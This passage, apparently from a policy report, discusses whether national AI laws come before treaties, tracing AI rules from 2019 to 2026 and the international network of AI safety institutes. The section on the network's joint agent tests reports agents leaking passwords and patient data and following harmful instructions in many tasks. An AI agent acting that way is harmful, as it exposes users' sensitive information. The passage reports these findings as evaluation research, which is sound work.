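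Downs and colleagues base their argument on a set of cases, many from arms control. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. The US was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. The next agreement, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They also cite research from 1994 which found that the Montreal Protocol mostly codified CFC cuts that polluters were ready to make anyway. That finding probably fits the original protocol better than the full phase-out that the parties agreed to later.

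Enforcement tended to grow as rules became more demanding. Governments that accepted deeper trade commitments in the 1990s also made it much easier for the World Trade Organization to authorise retaliation. An international limit on oil discharges at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978, and tankers released at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

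Downs and colleagues admit that some cases fit their argument poorly. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race had no provisions for punishing cheats, yet one of them cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 percent. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the earlier arms build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is plausible, but it also shows that depth is hard to measure, because almost any treaty can be made to look shallow by revising the estimate of what states would have done without it.

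Governments may also avoid treaties they expect to find hard to keep. Democracies generally join more environmental agreements than other states. But Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders have a reason to stay out of the more legally binding agreements, because they expect voters to punish them for breaking a promise.

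### A currency rule that countries could accept when they liked

The best-known statistical dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the IMF. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions. If an importer owes money abroad, for example, the government must let the importer obtain the foreign currency to pay. New IMF members can keep their existing restrictions for as long as they like, but once they accept Article VIII, they cannot withdraw from it. Half take about 31 years or more to accept.

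This commitment is well suited to research because countries accepted it at different times and the IMF published which ones restricted payments. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for countries that had not. Some of that gap must reflect differences in wealth and stability, so Simmons compared countries in similar economic circumstances and estimated a 69 percent chance of restricting payments for those that had accepted the article and an 87 percent chance for those that had not.

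The difference of 18 points varied with time, peaking at about 27 points two years after a country had last restricted payments and almost disappearing after six. Simmons attributes compliance to concern for reputation. The IMF rarely punishes anyone, but a government that has just opened its markets needs to convince investors that it will keep them open, and it would lose their trust by breaking a legal promise. A country's reputation for the rule of law predicted compliance well, but democracy did not. Neighbours also influenced whether countries accepted the article. When the share of a region's countries that had accepted it rose by ten points, the rate at which the others accepted it rose by about 31 percent.

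Simmons controlled for economic conditions but did not model the possibility that countries accepted the article because they had already decided to comply. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used the same data to examine what countries did before they signed. In roughly the last four years before signature, the share that restricted payments fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. Once von Stein allowed for economic conditions, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. This fits the IMF's practice of pressing members to lift their restrictions before suggesting that they sign.

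Von Stein then tried to account for unmeasured causes. A government that has recently come to favour free markets is more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, so an ordinary regression wrongly attributes the effect of that change to the treaty. Her model jointly estimates which countries sign and when signatories and non-signatories restrict payments, and it allows unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restricting payments. The correlation was strong for signatories. The treaty's estimated effect was 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing after that. By her calculation, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that a standard model would attribute to the treaty. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens for countries that were already going to comply.

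### How much of the effect was selection?

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, published with von Stein's article. They accept that signatories are a selected group, since normally only a government that expects to comply would take on the political burden of a binding promise. But they argue that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, because a government that meant to comply may be tempted to stop when conditions change. They also argue that some governments may lift restrictions early because they intend to sign, in which case part of the fall in restrictions before signature is an effect of the treaty.

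Von Stein had already addressed that last point. If governments were easing restrictions to protect their future reputation, they should have kept them low after signing, but restrictions rose again about two years later. The countries that eventually signed had also been less restrictive than the rest long before they did so. Both facts suggest that much of the change would have happened without signing, though they don't rule out that governments eased some restrictions because they expected to sign.

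The technical criticism is more damaging. Simmons and Hopkins show that von Stein's model includes a variable that predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes its estimates unreliable. They also reran the model without its correction for selection. The effect rose only from 13 points to 16, so selection explains little of the gap between 13 and Simmons's 27. Most of the gap came from other modelling choices, mainly how each model accounted for the time since a country last restricted payments. With von Stein's method of handling time, Simmons's original model would have produced an effect of about 12 points. This is a good defence against the charge of selection, but it also means that the original figure of 27 was sensitive to how the model handled time.

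Simmons and Hopkins then tried to pair each signatory with a non-signatory that had the same record of past restrictions and was similar in income, trade and other signs of a government's will to liberalise, such as membership of the world trade system. They found partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments, though the margin of error was wide, from 4 to 43 points.

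About 70 percent of the matched signatories restricted payments four years before signing, and 66 percent still did so the year before. Across all signatories, as von Stein showed, the share had fallen to 31 percent by then. The matched comparison therefore mostly covers countries that signed before they had changed their conduct, where a treaty can make the most difference. It is decent evidence that Article VIII changed what those countries did. It is much weaker evidence about countries that had already lifted their restrictions, and it cannot rule out hidden differences between the paired countries.

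Countries often signed what they already practised, but not always, and making the promise seems to have helped some of them through the first year or two.

### Two hundred and twenty-four studies

One currency rule is limited evidence about treaties in general. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer, and his colleagues published a much wider review. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effect numerically, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, where Hoffman describes the work. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they could combine the results of about 82 of these studies, which covered 53 treaties.

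Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the review found no measurable effect overall. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. The team had already included the comparison by enforcement in its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so the finding did not come from searching the results for a pattern.

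The finding about enforcement agrees with Downs and colleagues, although their older article relied on a model and a handful of cases. But the finding has the same weakness as the raw figures on Article VIII, because the states that accept sanctions may be the ones that were most determined to comply. The contrast between trade and other subjects also needs some caution. To compare very different outcomes, the reviewers converted each result into a measure of how clearly it differs from zero, and that measure grows with the amount of data. Studies of trade often count every pair of countries in every year, so they can detect small effects that a study of a hundred governments would miss.

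Some treaties attract states that do not practise what they sign. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for breaking them. If so, selection makes a treaty look worse than it is. The orchestra story also fails here, because a government that expects no penalty can sign a treaty it has no intention of following.

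The review also found larger effects when studies measured a treaty's effects from signature rather than ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. But the same pattern would appear if governments changed their conduct first and signed afterwards, as many did with Article VIII.

### Conduct, law and the date of the text

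These studies all measure what governments and people do once a treaty exists. None records whether a major state had a binding law on the subject when negotiations began, and conduct is a poor guide to whether it did. For example, a country without tankers complies with a tanker rule whether or not it has a law on tankers. Countries comply with Article VIII by lifting their rules on foreign currency payments, so those readiest to sign were the ones that regulated these payments least.

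A state may adopt a practice before it signs an agreement but after others have written it. The IMF's rules date from the 1940s, so a country that accepted Article VIII in 1990 was conforming, often after years of IMF encouragement, to an existing text. Britain similarly wrote its data protection act to fit Convention 108.

The studies therefore provide little evidence about the strict version of the sequencing claim, because an average across 133 countries cannot show whether any indispensable state had prior rules. But two thirds of the matched signatories were still restricting payments a year before they signed, which is evidence against the more extreme idea that every country has to conform before it joins.

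If most treaties are shallow, most of them follow existing practice. This slightly supports the historical version of the claim, because that practice may rest on national law. But it may also have other causes, as when consumers gave up CFC sprays before any government banned them. A direct test would list technologies, including those that never got a treaty, and record which major states had binding laws on each when talks opened or could have opened.

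For the strategic version, a treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires countries to change, matters more than the dates. As more countries regulate at home, a treaty that matches their laws requires less change, so it needs less enforcement and is easier to agree on. It also achieves less, because the national laws have already made most of the changes. This is a good route if enough countries are willing to legislate alone. If the important ones are not, the treaty has to require large changes from them, and it will need enforcement.

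## In what order have AI rules arrived so far?

Governments agreed on principles for AI in 2019, before any major state had a binding law specifically on AI. China, the EU and several American states have since legislated. Diplomats have meanwhile produced two AI treaties, but neither appears to have taken effect.

| Date | Step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD principles | Nobody |
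| August 2023 | China's generative AI measures take effect | Firms offering generative AI to the public in China |
| October and November 2023 | G7 code of conduct, Bletchley Declaration | Nobody |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Firms that sell or use AI in the EU, in stages from 2025 |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention opens for signature | Nobody until enough signatories ratify |
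| January 2026 | California's frontier AI law takes effect | Developers of the largest models |
| June 2026 | US directive to Anthropic | One company |
| July 2026 | 29 countries sign the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | Its member states, once it takes effect |
| September 2026 | Call for control of frontier AI, White House pledge | Nobody |

### Principles and a shared definition

The OECD's members and six other countries adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. Under these principles, AI systems should be secure, people should be able to challenge their results, and organisations should be accountable for the systems they run. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

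EU data protection law has restricted decisions made entirely by computer since a 1995 directive, which complicates the claim that principles came first. But the rule covers any such decision, however simple the software, so it is hard to call it a law on AI.

The OECD's most lasting contribution was probably its definition of an AI system. The current wording, from November 2023, defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU AI Act, California's frontier AI law and the Council of Europe's convention all use close variants, which has so far limited the problem of incompatible definitions.

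For frontier AI, the first principles and the first American rule appeared on the same day. On 30 October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code that asks developers to test advanced models, report on their limits and protect them from theft. That day President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, under a Cold War statute on defence production. American officials had worked on both texts, so neither is likely to have caused the other. Two days later the US, China and other countries agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

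Some voluntary promises later became law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. The following year, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

### China and the EU

China's first binding rules on AI covered recommendation algorithms, from March 2022, and synthetic media such as deepfakes, from January 2023. Its measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, about ten weeks before the G7 code. They require a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures extend China's existing controls on online content, so the OECD probably had little influence on them. They do not apply to a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public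 in China.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties arrive in stages:

- Since February 2025 the act has banned certain uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
- Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to meet transparency duties. If a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.
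- Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.
- From 2 December 2027 the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are due to apply. The original date was August 2026. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices come later still.

The Commission has started to use its powers over general-purpose models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three European policy groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims.

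### The American states and Washington

California's law, signed in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. OpenAI's June blueprint counts Illinois as the third state in this group.

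These rules already differ in ways that matter. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's rules on systemic risk but fall outside California's law. A developer would have three days to report an incident to New York but two weeks to report it to California. Governments could still reconcile these rules fairly easily, because few companies have long-standing procedures built around them.

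The federal government has mostly used orders and promises. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so only a court or Congress can release companies from those laws.

The most forceful federal step came in June 2026 and targeted one company. According to Anthropic's account in Digital Watch, a newsletter on digital policy, a government directive required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including foreign staff and people living in the US, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In practice, the company had to withdraw both models from all customers. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* describes the restrictions as export controls and reports that Anthropic did not think they were warranted. French President Macron called it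 a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist".

The directive resembles the export licences that governments introduced for chemical weapons precursors in 1984. Both restrict who may obtain a dangerous product but set no safety standards for the firm that makes it.

On 29 September the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the pledge has no legal force, whereas the EU can fine the same companies up to 3 percent of their global turnover.

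Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme or pay at least $1 million a day. This and all other pending bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### A treaty and a law written side by side

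The Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU AI Act are the best test of cause and effect so far, because officials wrote them during the same years. The Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty in 2019, before the European Commission proposed the act. Negotiations on the text started in 2022. That November, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU and told it to keep the convention compatible with the draft act. The act carried considerable weight in the talks because 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members are EU states. The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and EU governments gave final approval to the act four days later.

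The convention published by the Council of Europe (2024) shares some of the act's approach. Parties must scale their measures to the severity and probability of harm, much as the act puts stricter duties on riskier uses. Both texts exclude defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. But the convention does not list banned uses or set fines. Each party only has to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

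There is less evidence that the convention influenced the act. Their definitions of AI are similar, but both came from the OECD. The act also makes some organisations assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, and the Council of Europe was working on such assessments at the time. But the European Parliament had its own reasons to want this duty and might well have added it anyway. The EU would almost certainly have passed the act without the convention. The convention would probably exist without the act too, since work on it began earlier, but its terms might have been different.

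When the EU signed the convention in September 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "Europe's AI Act is going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's framework convention*. That was an exaggeration, because countries that join the convention do not have to adopt the act's rules on testing, market access or penalties. They must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, which can be administrative instead of legislative. A government with a strict law can therefore keep it, and one without a law may not need to pass one.

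The treatment of private firms shows how much freedom parties have. During the talks, the US and several allies wanted the convention to focus on public bodies, while the EU wanted it to cover companies as well. Under the compromise, the convention applies in full to public authorities, such as a state hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first, and to firms acting for them. For other private firms, such as an employer that uses AI to sort job applications, the government must "address" the risks, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice.

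The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists declarations from three parties. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private firms, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act and, where relevant, its other laws. Because the EU had already passed the AI Act, joining the treaty changes little for European companies. Downs and colleagues would call the treaty shallow, at least for the EU.

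Few governments have hurried to ratify the convention, though a shallow treaty should be easy to ratify. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ceremony in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. There is then a wait of at least three months, so it can't take effect before 2027.

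Two years is not unusually slow, since Convention 108 on data protection took more than four to enter into force. But countries that joined Convention 108 gained freer data transfers, while joining the AI convention does not give a country's companies easier access to foreign markets.

### The international moves of 2026

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan (People's Daily Online, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), as well as Brazil and Serbia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry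 said that China was the first country to approve it and that the organisation had 38 founding members (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

The agreement is a treaty that sets up an organisation, and it does not seem to regulate AI. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, an article for China's state news agency, say that it covers the organisation's purposes, functions, structure, membership and voting. The organisation's priorities are to train people in developing countries, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. Sun and Zhou add that joining will not unnecessarily limit any country's AI development. Governments with no AI law could therefore sign the agreement easily. China regulated generative AI at home three years earlier, but nothing published about the agreement suggests that other members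 would be asked to copy those rules.

The September call for control of frontier AI commits its signatories to less, although it asks for more. Leaders of 20 countries and von der Leyen launched it on 21 September, and a 21st country had joined by the next day. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as a demand for binding safety measures, but the wording in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is softer. "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" is listed among the things companies should do, and the leaders never promise to pass a law requiring it. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members only to "explore" a new institution.

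Kazakhstan signed both the September call and the Shanghai agreement, so countries have not split neatly into two camps. The US has joined neither. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same session UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In November he called on countries to develop one within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

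The EU also renewed its push for a global pact that month. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reports that European officials see an opportunity because Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly over voters' worries about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In Putnam's terms, European officials hope the American win-set has grown, and they are not waiting for Congress to pass an AI law first.

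The US has meanwhile been building a different kind of agreement through Pax Silica, an alliance on the supply chains behind AI. Washington planned to have its partners endorse a wider economic security pact on 15 November. EU countries objected to the text's vague definitions, how it dealt with superintelligence, and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The EU has an AI Act to protect, so it has more to lose from a loosely worded pact than a country with no such law.

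### Applying the four dates

The order depends on whether we are dating rules for AI in general or rules for the risks of frontier models.

| | AI in general | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| First national law in a major state | 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms | 2023, US reporting order, revoked in 2025; 2025, EU duties for the largest models |
| First international principle | 2019, OECD | 2023, G7 code and Bletchley Declaration |
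| First operative international rule | None of substance | None |
| Spread of national law | From 2024 | From 2026, in American states |

The closest thing to an international AI rule in force is a clause in a digital trade agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, which first took effect in 2021. The parties promise only to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. National laws are spreading faster. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan brought general AI laws into force in early 2026.

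For AI in general, shared principles came before binding national laws. For frontier AI, the two arrived together. Governments have negotiated treaties while writing their laws, but no treaty is yet as far along as those laws. The closest historical parallel is data protection, where shared principles also came before most of the early national laws and the treaty took effect even later.

The OECD principles are weak evidence that international agreement led to domestic rules. They supplied a definition, but China was mainly extending its controls on online content, and the EU had its own market to regulate. The evidence that national law is now producing international rules is also modest, because only the EU has ratified the convention that the AI Act shaped.

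China and the EU already have binding AI rules, so any AI treaty that takes effect from now on will come after domestic law. A future AI treaty therefore cannot be a counterexample to the strict claim that domestic regulation must come first. The US, home to the leading AI companies, is the important exception because its binding rules on frontier safety come from states, which cannot make treaties.

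## Can AI safety institutes lead without regulation behind them?

No substantial AI treaty is in force, but since 2024 governments' AI safety institutes have tested models together and begun to agree on methods. Most of these institutes have no legal power over AI developers. If they could build an effective international regime anyway, domestic regulation would not have to come first.

### What the institutes are allowed to do

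Britain set up its institute inside its science ministry in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US also announced an institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, a federal agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), he told the center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

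Neither the British nor the American institute can force a developer to hand over a model, so they test only what companies agree to share. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company later that year.

The EU AI Office, founded in 2024, is different because it is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

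| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel access to a model? | No | No | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU, but developers need no prior approval |
| Can it share confidential results abroad? | Only as its agreements with developers allow | Only as its agreements with developers allow | Yes, with foreign regulators that guarantee confidentiality |

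The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities", and an institute that regulates nobody may not qualify. A country without domestic regulation might then find it harder both to get evidence from the EU and to act on it.

Japan founded its institute in February 2024 inside a government technology agency, and Singapore based its own at a university the same year. Canada and South Korea followed in November 2024, and India announced a network of universities and research centres in January 2025. None of these bodies seems able to compel access to a model or block its release. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the country's institute a statutory basis, but the science ministry enforces the law.

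Governments can also easily change an institute that has no statute of its own. Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to drop "safety" from the American institute's name and give it new priorities.

### Three joint tests

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. In December 2025 the members renamed the network from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US now takes part, in NIST's words, to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

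Members have published three joint tests. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they did not need its developer's permission. They found that small differences in method could change the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a June 2025 exercise in which nine members checked whether models' safeguards held up across ten languages. In July 2025 the same nine published a test of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The US co-led the pilot but did not take part in the two later exercises.

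*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes translated 156 tasks from English into eight other languages. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, but one tweet contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks the user what to do. Two other models graded each attempt, as did people at the institutes.

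One agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 percent. The grading models were also unreliable. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other. They differed over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graded every attempt as a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked attempts as impossible to assess. The French and Canadian chapters give different English pass rates for the same agent, 60 and 57 percent. The gap is only about five tasks, but if a law set the pass mark at 58 percent, it would lead to a dispute over whether the company could sell its product.

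A pass rate can mislead even when everyone agrees on it. One agent leaked less information in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian researchers concluded that this was because it was worse at using the tools it needed to follow a harmful instruction, not because it was more careful. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. In the cybersecurity part, the test environment had faults in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities.

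These are useful lessons for anyone writing a testing law. But the institutes were studying their methods more than the products, and Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested.

### What the network has agreed

After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published eight points of consensus, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state what they are testing for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain their results are. They had not settled how much evaluators should reveal, because a detailed account of a dangerous capability might help someone reproduce it. Canada's institute later argued for openness, with exceptions for material such as test questions on weapons, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice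 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for independent evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. Much of it concerns elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a poor prompt may lead an evaluator to wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. It also recommends checking automated grades against human ones, which the test of agents had shown to be necessary.

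The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave. The members plan to address agents next. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the members have not agreed on what result would make a model too dangerous to release. It does not oblige any government or company to do anything, so it is not yet an operative international rule under the four-date test.

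The network did show that an institute without regulatory powers can shape an international text. The network's guidance builds mainly on a draft by NIST, which is not a regulator. This fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that technical experts who get involved early have the most influence over standards.

The guidance could still gain legal force in Europe. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which requires their tests to be valid and reproducible. If the AI Office used the network's methods to judge those tests, developers would have a strong reason to adopt those methods. In most other member countries, a company could ignore them without breaking any law.

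### Compared with bank supervisors and data authorities

Like the network's guidance, the Basel Committee's agreement on bank capital was not legally binding, but the committee's members already supervised banks. After they agreed, the American supervisor of national banks took only about six months to publish a binding version. If the network agreed on a test for agents now, Britain's institute could run it on models that companies chose to provide. If a company refused, the institute could complain publicly or ask ministers for a law.

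Data protection authorities had a different advantage. They could stop something companies needed, as the French authority did with Fiat's staff records. An AI safety institute can withhold only its own help. Some developers value that help because governments have experts and secret information on weapons that companies lack, but a developer that did not want it would lose little by refusing.

The comparison is a little unfair because the network is only two years old, whereas the Basel Committee took 13 years to agree on a capital ratio. But the institutes will not gain the powers that bank supervisors had from the start just by waiting, because only their own governments can grant them.

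Even without such powers, the institutes can make later regulation easier. Countries that use the same tests before they legislate are less likely to write incompatible tests into law. Trained staff may matter even more, because a country can pass a law in a few months but usually can't train a team of evaluators that quickly. The institutes already have such staff, whereas many countries have the necessary aviation laws but lack qualified people to apply them.

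The joint tests have spread this experience unevenly. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's role and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the test of agents. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for that test, and Canada translated tasks and analysed results, but there is no record of either running a model in any of the three exercises. The published documents don't explain this division of labour, and the two countries may have preferred it. Still, a country that has only translated tasks and graded results will find it harder to check a developer's claims alone.

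Smaller groups can share the work more equally. Singapore and South Korea followed the test of agents with a joint study of how agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) says that all its authors contributed equally and that the study let each institute learn from the other.

### Should research come before rules?

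Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that international research should come before regulation at any level. He proposes a cycle in which researchers identify a technology's risks, governments write rules that address them, and the rules fund more research. Rules written without good research, he argues, are likely to become outdated or even make the technology worse. He wants an international body to do the research because data, computing power and experts are too scarce for most countries to gather alone. He prefers a body modeled on the UN's climate panel, which regularly reviews the state of the science, because it would need less money than a shared laboratory.

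Frazier's main example is car safety. American insurers and regulators study accident reports, design crash tests around them and publish the results, and regulators then update their standards. But a crash tester can buy a car from any dealer, while an institute that wants to test an AI model before its release has to get it from the only company that has it. Some of the information about cars also comes from reports that the law requires. So the car example supports doing research before writing detailed safety standards, but it suggests that researchers first need a few basic legal powers, such as a right to see accident reports.

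Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They consider a central AI authority premature and prefer many overlapping networks, so that if one fails, others can carry on. They point to the internet, which works without a central governing body. But internet standards need little enforcement because a computer that ignores them cannot exchange data with the rest, whereas a company that skips a safety test can still sell its model.

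The most serious objection to relying on voluntary research is that developers can withdraw access. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who sees their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe too hard risk losing access. An institute that depends on this access has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developers, even if they never threaten to withdraw it.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers and others welcomed the idea in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), but asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The companies can choose whether to accept these conditions, but a law could make them compulsory.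 It would be most useful when an evaluator finds something that could delay a profitable release, because that is when a voluntary promise is weakest.

The research is still useful. Evaluators can learn a lot from open models, as they did in the pilot, and the most cooperative companies may keep their promises for years. But the evidence will tend to come from companies that are willing to be tested, and those may not be the companies that most need testing.

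### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada wants to go beyond a network. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had discussed it with ministers from the G7 and other G20 countries, but the report names no government that had agreed to join. On 3 December Solomon was still saying that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

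Carney knows the model well, having chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its treatment of the world's most important banks shows how it gets results without binding rules of its own:

1. National supervisors collect data on the size of their largest banks and their links with other institutions.
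2. The FSB uses a scoring method from the Basel Committee to publish a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.
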